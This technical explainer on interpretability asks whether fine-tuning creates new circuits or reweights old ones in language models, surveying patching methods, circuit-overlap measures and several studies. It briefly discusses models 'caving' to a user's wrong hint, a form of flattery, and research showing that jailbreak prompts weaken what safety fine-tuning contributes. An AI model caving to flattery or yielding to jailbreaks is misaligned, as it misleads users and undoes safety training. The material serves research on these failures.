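# When does fine-tuning create a new circuit, and when does it reweight an existing mechanism?

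## Circuits, fine-tuning and three meanings of "new"

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a dataset much smaller than the one it first learned from. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat assistant, a coding tool or a model that refuses dangerous requests. It usually changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, but not its architecture. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal computations produce its behavior, try to find out what those changes do. Some studies report that fine-tuning built a new circuit. Others report that it only reweighted a mechanism the base model already had, meaning it changed how strongly or when existing parts act.

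*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a case of reweighting. It examines why a model gives up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"), a failure the paper calls caving. A few parts of the network mattered most, and base models already had them. The authors conclude that later training seems to change when and how strongly models use these parts. Whether that makes the fine-tuned behavior old or new depends on what one counts as the same mechanism. This matters when a developer claims that training removed a behavior, because a mechanism that training only weakened may still be there.

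### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At each token's position, the stream is the original vector plus everything the layers have added there so far. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

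A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much the head attends to that key's position. The head then averages the value vectors from these positions in proportion to the attention, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. So the query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so training could change one without changing the other.

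The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labor in which heads move and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

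The contributions add up but are not independent. A late head's output depends on what earlier components wrote, because the head reads from the stream they wrote to.

### From a network to a circuit

In a graph of the model, the nodes are the components (attention heads and MLP layers), and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task.

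The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that is tiny by present standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others carry this information to the last position and steer attention away from "John", and a final group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

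The main tool for finding such heads is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, in which the researcher saves all the activations (the intermediate vectors).
2. A corrupt run on a prompt that lacks the decisive information, for instance one with three unrelated names.
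3. A patched run, which repeats one of the two but swaps in a single component's activation from the other.

A component was necessary in the clean run if inserting its corrupt activation breaks that run, and sufficient in the corrupt run if inserting its clean activation restores the clean behavior. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant, path patching, which restricts the swap to the connection between two components and so tests an edge instead of a node. Gupta and colleagues used plain activation patching on much larger models, resetting eight heads to the output they give when the prompt contains no hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while resetting eight heads picked at random reversed at most 8%.

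Ablation removes a component's contribution. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the component's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, which erases the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. The more obvious method, setting the output to zero, gave them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones.

Ablation also gives the usual test of a whole circuit, faithfulness. One ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues scored performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. With only the circuit's heads running, the average differed by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit was 87% faithful. (All the MLP layers stayed on throughout, so this is a statement about heads.)

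A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient for a task, but the model may have other circuits that can also do it. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task. Each is fully faithful but is only half of the mechanism. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the main heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The score also depends on how the circuit is tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components with keeping only the chosen edges. Keeping every outgoing edge raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

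### What fine-tuning changes

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights without adding heads or layers. Full fine-tuning can change every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that takes fewer computing resources, freezes the base model's matrices and learns a correction for some of them. It replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. Adding BA into W afterwards gives a model of the original shape. So "new circuit" can hardly mean added components. It also can't mean different weights, because then every fine-tuned model would have new circuits and no study would need to look for them.

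Two extreme cases suggest that neither the size nor the location of a weight change determines whether a circuit is new. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Almost every weight would differ, but the computation would be the same. Conversely, when two positions nearly tie for a head's attention, a small change to the query matrix can make the head copy something else. The same applies to LoRA's correction, although it is often stored in a separate file and looks like an added module. BA may amplify a direction that W already writes, or it may write one that W does not.

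Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights back into the fine-tuned model for the heads they had identified. If training had built caving into those weights, copying them back should have changed the amount of caving, but it barely did. The method can detect an effect, since copying the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model raised caving. However, the copied heads still read a residual stream that fine-tuned layers have written to, so the result rules out only those query and output weights.

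The amount of training is also a poor guide. In the same study, the Llama-3.1-8B base model was fine-tuned using LoRA on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint. In chat format, the fine-tuned model caved at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, although it also answered fewer questions correctly when there was no hint.

### A split that always exists

Perhaps the trouble is with weights, and one should compare what the layers output. For any layer and any state x of the residual stream,

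fine-tuned layer(x) = base layer(x) + [fine-tuned layer(x) − base layer(x)].

In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) build a measure on this identity. They call the first term the pre-training component and the bracket the fine-tuning component. They motivate the split informally by treating the base model as a sum of circuits to which fine-tuning adds more. The fine-tuning component is then the sum of the added circuits, which an appendix describes as "the combination of all circuits created during fine-tuning". They then drop the assumption about circuits and prove that the split exists for every fine-tuned model, whatever the training method.

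The proof is general because it accepts as a building block any function that takes the stream and a layer number and returns a vector to add. The difference between two layers is such a function, whether or not it corresponds to anything one would call a circuit. Suppose training only makes one head write 1.5 times as strongly. If the old output was a, the new one is 1.5a, and the "new circuit" is 0.5a, a scaled-down copy of the old head. If training silences the head, the "new circuit" is −a. Both changes are plain reweighting. A layer that had learned a computation the base model lacked would also leave a nonzero difference, and the algebra would not distinguish it from reweighting.

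The split can also err in the opposite direction, because it runs the base model's layers on the fine-tuned model's residual stream. If training changes an early layer and this causes a late head with unchanged weights to attend to a different token, the split attributes the head's changed output to pre-training.

The split can be used to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response. The TuCo score (for Tuning Contribution) sums the fine-tuning component over all layers at the last token, does the same for the pre-training component, and divides the size of the first sum by the two sizes added together. The score runs from 0 to 1. Nuti and colleagues showed that multiplying the fine-tuning component by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 shifted the opinions that models of up to 13 billion parameters expressed. Three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around safety training,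 lowered the score. It was also lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed, clearly so in four of the six models they tested. This is decent evidence that such attacks weaken whatever fine-tuning contributed, but the score can't distinguish a new circuit from an existing one that fine-tuning strengthened.

### Three criteria, and a model on which they disagree

Whether a mechanism is old or new depends on the rule for deciding when two mechanisms are the same. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organization of activations, representational units and transformations that together produce a behavior. This usage is broad enough to allow at least three such rules.

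- The mechanism is the same if the same components, joined by the same edges, carry the behavior in both models. Researchers usually test this by measuring how far two circuits overlap.
- The mechanism is the same if both models reach the answer by the same algorithm, wherever in the network the steps take place. The tests come from causal abstraction, which asks whether interventions on a network have the effects that a simpler algorithm predicts.
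- Nothing is new if the fine-tuned model only recombines features that the base model already had, a feature being a property of the input or output that a model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Here the tool is often a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained on both models at once.

Whether one can recover the old mechanism is a separate question, because a fine-tuned model might produce its behavior in an entirely new way and still contain the old mechanism, unused but intact.

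An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. In a model completing the sentence about Mary and John, only two heads matter. The early head detects the repeated name and writes two facts at the last position: which name it was (John) and its place among the two names at the start (second). The late head attends to one of those two names and copies it to the output. In the base model, the late head's query uses the name, so the head attends to whichever name isn't John. Fine-tuning changes the query matrix so that the query uses the place instead, and the head attends to whichever name isn't second. Both models answer "Mary", and their answers also match on other ordinary sentences of this form.

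Activation patching can. Keep the original sentence, and replace the early head's output with its output on another sentence:

| Source of the early head's output | Repeated name | Where it first stood | Base model answers | Fine-tuned model answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John gave (no swap) | John | second | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | first | Mary | John |
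| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | second | John | Mary |

Someone who compares components would call the mechanism old, because both models use the same two heads and the same edge between them. Someone who compares algorithms would call it new, because one model excludes a name and the other excludes a position, and they give opposite answers in both patched runs. This second verdict depends on how finely the steps are described, since a coarser description, "find the repeated name and give the other", would fit both models on ordinary sentences. Someone who compares features would call it a new combination of old features, because the base model already represented both name and position.

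The miniature is plausible in this respect. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that steer attention in GPT-2 small pass on both a name signal and a position signal, and that the position signal has the larger effect.

In the miniature, the early head still writes the name, so restoring the late head's old query matrix would fully recover the old mechanism. If fine-tuning had also stopped the early head from writing the name, this repair would fail because the late head would depend on a signal that was no longer there.

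## Comparing circuits by their components

In the miniature, only two heads mattered and a single edge joined them, so one could compare components at a glance. Real models have far more candidates, since every component can read from every earlier one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. To find out whether a circuit survived fine-tuning, researchers score every node or edge in the model before and after, keep the highest-scoring ones from each, and measure how much the two sets overlap. Two studies used this method and got similar-looking data, but one concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit and the other that it only "gates" an old one.

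### Scoring edges and choosing a cutoff

The most direct score comes from patching one edge at a time, but this is slow. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of every swap at once. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(k), for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupt prompt. The term gᵥ(k) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts, z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), where z and z′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupt prompts. This gradient measures how much the loss would change if v's input changed slightly. The product estimates how much the loss would change if v received u's corrupt output instead of its clean one.

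An older method, EAP, takes the gradient only at the clean prompt. This fails when the loss is flat there but changes closer to the corrupt prompt. Averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five, makes this error less likely.

The first factor in the score of u → v depends on everything upstream of u, and the gradient depends on everything downstream of v. If fine-tuning makes a later component rely more on v's output, the score can rise even though u and v work exactly as before.

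Hanna and colleagues then select edges by the absolute size of their scores, because an edge that works against the right answer also belongs to the mechanism. They check the circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 means it behaves like the corrupt run and 1 means it matches the full model. On GPT-2 small, they aim for a circuit with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

Fine-tuning adds no components, so it adds no edges. A "new" edge in the fine-tuned model's circuit is one whose score has risen past the cutoff. Its earlier score may have been zero or just below the cutoff.

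### Measures of overlap

Call the base model's circuit A and the fine-tuned model's circuit B, each a set of nodes or a set of edges. Jaccard overlap is the number of items they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J runs from 0 to 1 and is symmetric in the two circuits, which is a drawback when training adds to a circuit. Suppose the fine-tuned circuit B contains all 50 edges of the original circuit A and 50 others. Then J = 50/100 = 0.5. Two circuits of 60 edges that share 40 also have J = 40/80 = 0.5, even though a third of the original edges are missing from the new circuit.

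Containment, the share of the old circuit found in the new one, distinguishes these cases:

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Containment is 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. However, it ignores additions, so it would be 1 even if B were the entire network.

Rank correlation needs no cutoff. One lists all n edges by score in each model and compares the two lists. The usual version is Spearman's,

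ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an edge's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). The trouble is that most edges hardly affect the task, and they make up most of the list. Hanna and colleagues call a closely related measure, Kendall's correlation, flawed for this reason. Ranks also discard size. If training halved every score, ρ would still be 1, although this would be a plain case of reweighting.

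*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sizes of edge effects. Its Circuit Distance is the sum, over all edges, of the absolute difference between an edge's effect in one model and its effect in the other. This detects a change that halves every edge's effect, but it can't distinguish a weakened circuit from a partly replaced one. Halving two edges of strength 1 gives a distance of 1, and so does silencing one of them. In the paper's fine-tuning runs on Mistral-7B, attention components changed more than MLP layers, even on a pronoun task that the base model already got right more than 85% of the time. Scores for attention components also varied more between random samples of the same data, so part of that change may be noise in finding the circuit.

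Two circuits can share many components without sharing the important ones. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for two tasks, naming the country for a capital and naming the category a word belongs to, and found that their nodes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains some of the gap. But the circuits for price ranges and number sequences had a similar node overlap, 0.64, and each did well on the other's task. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, mostly because very low and very high overlaps are easy to interpret. Studies of fine-tuning tend to report intermediate overlaps, which are harder to interpret.

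### Arithmetic and the claim of a new circuit

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune their main model, Pythia-1.4B, on arithmetic tasks it initially did badly. They suspected that earlier studies had found little change because the base model could already do the tasks. For example, GPT-2 completes about 98% of the Mary and John sentences (studied by a different Wang and colleagues) correctly, which leaves little for training to improve.

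| Task | What the corrupt prompt changes | Base model, % correct | After LoRA (rank 32), % correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | The operation | 46.9 | 97.4 |
| The same, up to 500 | The operation | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| Multiplication and division | The operation | 39.75 | 96.25 |
| Continuing a number sequence | One term | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | The numbers or conditions | 18.8 | 92.8 |
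| Evaluating a linear function | The constant | 32.0 | 98.6 |

They ran EAP-IG with five interpolation steps at the start of training and at ten later checkpoints, using a fifth of the data, which they had kept out of training. They kept the top 5% of edges because their tasks were harder than those of Hanna and colleagues. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks before and during training. The exception was addition and subtraction, at 77.52% in the base model. As a further check, they changed between 10% and 90% of the prompts and extracted the circuits again. The circuits of the base and fine-tuned models changed less than those of a randomly initialized network, so the method was detecting structure that came from pretraining.

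During fine-tuning, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and changes became rarer as accuracy rose. Most added nodes were in the middle and later layers, and most added and removed edges were in the middle layers. The early layers changed very little. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning and two alternatives to LoRA, and for addition and subtraction in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. All three models date from 2021 to 2023 and are small by present standards. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganizes edges to form a new circuit, and they contrast this with earlier reports that it makes small additions to an existing one.

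### What the change rate counts

The figure of two to three comes from a change rate, which the paper defines for nodes and edges alike:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (size of the initial circuit) × 100%

This measures turnover during fine-tuning. If an edge drops out of the circuit at the third checkpoint and returns at the seventh, it adds two changes to the sum, even though the first and last circuits both include it. An edge whose score is near the cutoff could drop out and return several times. Determining whether the old mechanism survived requires comparing the first and last circuits. The paper also makes this comparison, in diagrams that color each node and edge as added, removed or unchanged, but it sets no threshold for how much must change before a circuit counts as new.

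Edges would probably change more than nodes under almost any kind of training. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head can lose 19 of its 20 edges and still count as unchanged. Hanna and colleagues found a similar gap between circuits for different tasks in the same model. Even unrelated tasks had a node overlap of around 0.25, while their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. A ratio of two or three between edge and node change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ratio to expect from training that only reweighted an existing mechanism.

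Keeping a fixed number of edges also makes growth look like replacement. Suppose the base model's circuit has 50 edges, and fine-tuning adds ten strong ones without changing the old ones. If the researcher keeps the top 50 again, the ten new edges displace the ten weakest old ones. The comparison then shows ten edges added and ten removed, with a Jaccard overlap (J) of 40/60, or 0.67. Containment doesn't help, since it also falls, to 0.8, and for circuits of equal size it is just 2J/(1 + J). Wang, Hu and colleagues kept 5% of the edges in every circuit, so their comparison could not have shown pure addition, which is roughly what the earlier studies had reported.

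Then there is the question of what the base model's circuit was a circuit for. The paper defines faithfulness as

(1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%,

where F is a measure of performance, M the full model and C the circuit. The score is high if the circuit behaves like the model, whether or not the model is right. On sums up to 500 the base model gets nine in ten wrong, so a faithful circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers. It may contain the parts that read the operation and produce a number of plausible length, without any that add. Comparing it with the fine-tuned circuit then amounts to comparing guessing with adding, and a difference between the two is hardly surprising. It would be more informative to extract both circuits only from problems that the base model already solves, which for sums up to 100 is nearly half of them. If even those circuits differed, fine-tuning would have replaced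 a working method. Hanna and colleagues took a similar precaution on their category task, where they dropped the prompts on which GPT-2 small did poorly.

The changed edges may still be informative. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave a larger LoRA correction to the five layers in which edges had changed most. The model then answered 82.7% correctly on sums up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. Chen and colleagues instead restricted training on Mistral-7B to components of the base model's circuit and found no clear advantage over random components. Together, these results suggest that changes in a circuit show where a larger correction helps. They don't settle whether the result is a new circuit, because reweighting also happens in particular layers.

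### Knowledge conflicts and the claim of gating

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Rewired or Gated?*, using a task where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. A typical prompt is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", which the model can continue with either the false sport or the true one. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to follow users' requests. Both versions received the same text without a chat format, so differences in input could not affect the comparison. However, developers usually run the tuned models with a chat format, and the circuits could differ in that setting.

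Tuning reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement from 68% to 26% in Llama, from 65% to 22% in Qwen and from 87% to 37% in Gemma. The effect was narrow, however. When a longer passage made the same false claim with invented evidence, the models followed it nearly every time, both before and after tuning.

The change was classified by a rule fixed in advance, under which an overlap above 0.6 counts as high and one below 0.3 as low.

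| Node overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behavior | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Small | No change to explain |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

The nodes are attention heads, ranked by how much a small change in a head's output would shift the model between the two answers, and the edges are scored with EAP-IG. Node overlap was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Overlap among the top 50 edges was 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54, respectively. So all three count as gating. Llama's is strict gating, but the edge overlaps of Qwen and Gemma lie between the two bands, so their subtype is undetermined.

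Pandere and colleagues also tested whether the heads they had found cause the behavior. They strengthened or suppressed either the heads that favor the prompt or those that favor memory, and predicted in advance whether the model would follow false statements more or less often. All 36 predictions, covering six interventions on each of six models, had the right sign. The most convincing results came from suppressing the five main prompt-favoring heads. In the base models, the share of false statements that the model followed fell by 31 to 83 percentage points, whereas suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by an average of at most 3 points. Intervening on the memory heads had weaker effects. In Llama, these effects were no larger than those of some random sets of heads, though the predictions still counted as correct because the sign was right. The 36 tests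 reuse the same heads, so they are not 36 independent pieces of evidence.

The ablations make a good case that these heads control the behavior both before and after tuning, but they give less support to the claim that tuning reweighted them. The paper's index of each head's role compares its pull toward the prompt's answer with its pull toward the remembered one, and runs from −1 (memory) to +1 (prompt). On average it moved by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. These shifts are tiny compared with the drop of 40 to 50 points in behavior, and Qwen's is in the wrong direction. Since the index is a ratio, it would also stay the same if both of a head's pulls doubled. The paper therefore largely infers the reweighting from the fact that the behavior changed while the heads involved did not. But the heads could also be receiving different input from earlier layers, or the MLP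 layers, which the ranking of heads leaves out, could be contributing more.

### Overlaps as counts

Jaccard values are easy to misread because they fall quickly as circuits diverge. If two circuits have k items each and share s of them, then J = s/(2k − s), and so s = 2kJ/(1 + J). Qwen's edge overlap of 0.389 sounds like a circuit mostly gone. For two sets of 50 edges, however, it means that they share 28, which is more than half. Applying the formula to the overlaps that Pandere and colleagues report at other cutoffs gives these counts of shared edges, with the Jaccard values in brackets:

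| Edges kept in each model | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 (0.67) | 8 (0.67) | 8 (0.67) |
| 20 | 15 (0.60) | 15 (0.60) | 13 (0.48) |
| 50 | 38 (0.61) | 28 (0.39) | 35 (0.54) |
| 100 | 78 (0.64) | 52 (0.35) | 59 (0.42) |
| 1,000 | about 640 (0.47) | about 520 (0.35) | about 570 (0.40) |

All three families would count as strict gating with a cutoff of 10, and none would with a cutoff of 1,000. The cutoff of 50 was chosen in advance, so it wasn't picked to suit the results, but that doesn't show that 50 is the right number.

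"High" and "partial" overlap are not sharply different findings, since one edge or head can decide between them. With 50 edges in each set, 38 shared edges give an overlap of 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff, and 37 give 0.587, just below it. Llama shares exactly 38, so its label of strict gating depends on a single edge. To count as low, an overlap would have to drop to 23 shared edges. Qwen's node overlap is just as close to the cutoff. It is an average over two lists of ten heads. The base and tuned models share eight heads in one list and seven in the other, and one fewer in either would have put the average below 0.6. Another ranking of Qwen's heads gave nine shared heads out of ten, so its node verdict is safer than that margin suggests.

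Pandere and colleagues show that all these overlaps are far above chance, but two random sets of 50 edges from a graph of at least 87,000 would usually share none. Comparing circuits for different tasks gives a stricter test. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that their circuit for addition and subtraction shares 51 of its top 100 edges with their circuit for multiplication and division. Qwen's circuits before and after tuning share 52 of their top 100. The match is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ and the two kinds of arithmetic surely have much in common. Among the top 1,000 edges, but not the top 100, the overlaps differ clearly, with about 520 shared in Qwen and 357 in the arithmetic circuits. Still, circuits that most people would call different can share about half of their top 100 edges.

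### Whether nodes or edges decide

In both studies, the important nodes mostly stay the same, the edges change more, and the behavior changes a great deal. Under the decision rule of Pandere and colleagues, the arithmetic result would be gating with rewired edges, because that rule allows a verdict of rewiring only when node overlap is low. Under the reasoning of Wang, Hu and colleagues, Qwen, which exchanged 22 of its top 50 edges, would be a candidate for a new circuit. So the opposite labels come at least partly from the choice of whether nodes or edges determine the label.

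Comparing circuits by their edges can be useful because many heads can do the same general job, such as copying whatever they attend to, in several tasks. Such a head's contribution to a particular task depends on which components it reads from, and two circuits could use the same heads in a different order to compute different things. The circuits for the capitals and category tasks in GPT-2 small are a mild example, since they share many nodes but comparatively few edges.

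One argument for comparing nodes is that all the edges already existed before fine-tuning. An edge may enter the top 50 after only a slight rise in its score, and that counts as reweighting. Many practical tools also act on nodes. Pandere and colleagues want to know whether a method that steers or removes particular heads in a base model will work on the tuned version, which depends more on whether the heads are the same than on whether their connections are.

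Comparing nodes does not remove the problem, though, because the result depends on what counts as a node. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) treated each weight matrix inside a head or an MLP layer as a separate node. They fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B's parameters on four tasks, including the Mary and John sentences, and compared the 50 most important nodes before and after. Only 9 to 12 of the 50 (18% to 24%) were the same, a Jaccard overlap of 0.10 to 0.14, which counts as rewiring under the bands of 0.6 and 0.3. Training directly on a narrow task may change more than general instruction tuning does, but the finer division into nodes could also produce part of the difference. If a head's query matrix matters most before training and its value matrix matters most afterwards, comparing matrices shows a replacement where comparing heads would show no change.

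## When overlap of components misleads

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both copy the right answer to the output, and either is enough for the task. A search that prunes heads one at a time might test A first. The model still answers correctly without A because B is there, so the search drops A. Removing B then makes the answer wrong, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Two runs on the same model can therefore return two fully faithful circuits with a Jaccard overlap of zero. If one run had been on a base model and the other on its fine-tuned version, the zero overlap would look as if fine-tuning had replaced the whole circuit.

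The opposite error is just as easy to construct. In the miniature example with Mary and John, the two models had a component overlap of 1, even though one excluded a name and the other excluded a position. Both errors also occur in real models.

### Different edges for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the first error in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten fillers and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so there is no obvious reason for a model to use a different mechanism when the words change. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that drew on all four. They used three fresh samples of prompts per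 condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

Their search method, ACDC, works much like the search in the toy case. It goes through the edges, replaces what each one carries with its value from a corrupt prompt, and drops the edge if the model's output barely changes. The circuits kept about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and under 3% in the largest. In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing only the circuit always cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

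| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Circuit's accuracy on other bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385, and a circuit for rare words typically overlaps with one for common words by about 0.37. The difference due to word frequency is tiny, at 0.019, though it is statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who extracted only one circuit for each band might conclude from the low overlap that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

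The last two columns report a transfer test, in which each circuit runs on prompts from the other bands. Accuracy drops by one to three percentage points. The paper calls this combination of different edges and similar performance "phantom specialization".

Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones, so the two are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That seems plausible, since the pattern reversed in four of the five models on a second task, where the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger.

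The circuits do have a common core. Edges that appear in all five conditions are not enough alone, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those that appear in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Most edges found in only one condition seem to be accidents of the search, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three prompt samples.

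One of the paper's headline figures is that adding a band's "specific" edges to the core produces 81% to 97% as much gain on other bands as on the band itself. The paper defines specific edges as those found in one condition only. Yet in every model the gain on the band itself equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything in the full circuit outside the core. Some of those edges also belong to other bands' circuits, which would make the high transfer less surprising. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, because they come from running whole circuits.

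The 85-point gap between the strict test, which keeps only a circuit's chosen edges, and the loose test, which keeps every outgoing edge of its components, comes from the largest of these models. In that model, the edges common to all five conditions score 0.12 on the strict test and about 0.97 on the loose one. On the loose test, two circuits with the same heads would look interchangeable almost regardless of how the heads connect.

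To check whether the transfer test can fail, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads broke copying but not recall from the table, and removing MLP layers did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and one rule's circuit scored only 58% on the other rule, in a choice between two answers. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

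Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one family of models and changed only the frequency of words. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Their circuits also treat an edge as one item across all token positions, so the comparison could miss cases where two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions. The study changed the prompts and left the weights alone, so it shows that overlap can be low without a new mechanism, but not how often this happens after fine-tuning.

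### New heads in an old role

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did change the weights, by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched for the circuit again at several points in training. New heads joined the circuit, but they duplicated the functions of other heads. Existing heads also performed their functions more strongly.

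Some of the backup heads changed too. After three epochs, one behaved like a main head even though the main heads were still working, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The change is mostly in when an existing head acts, although someone comparing components might count the head as an addition.

The study's most useful measurement comes from running the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model. The figures below are average differences between the logits of the right and the wrong name. The last column is the new circuit's score minus the contribution that the paper attributes to the new components.

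| Epochs of fine-tuning | Full fine-tuned model | Its newly found circuit | The original circuit, run in the fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.8 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.2 |

Between the first and the hundredth epoch, the circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model, so comparing components would show more and more additions. Over the same period, the new heads came to matter less, as the original circuit's score rose from about 81% to 98% of the new circuit's score.

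This is good evidence that fine-tuning can add components without adding a mechanism. But GPT-2 small was already good at this task, and the training mainly increased its margin. A model that has to learn a new skill may well behave differently.

### Circuits found with different settings

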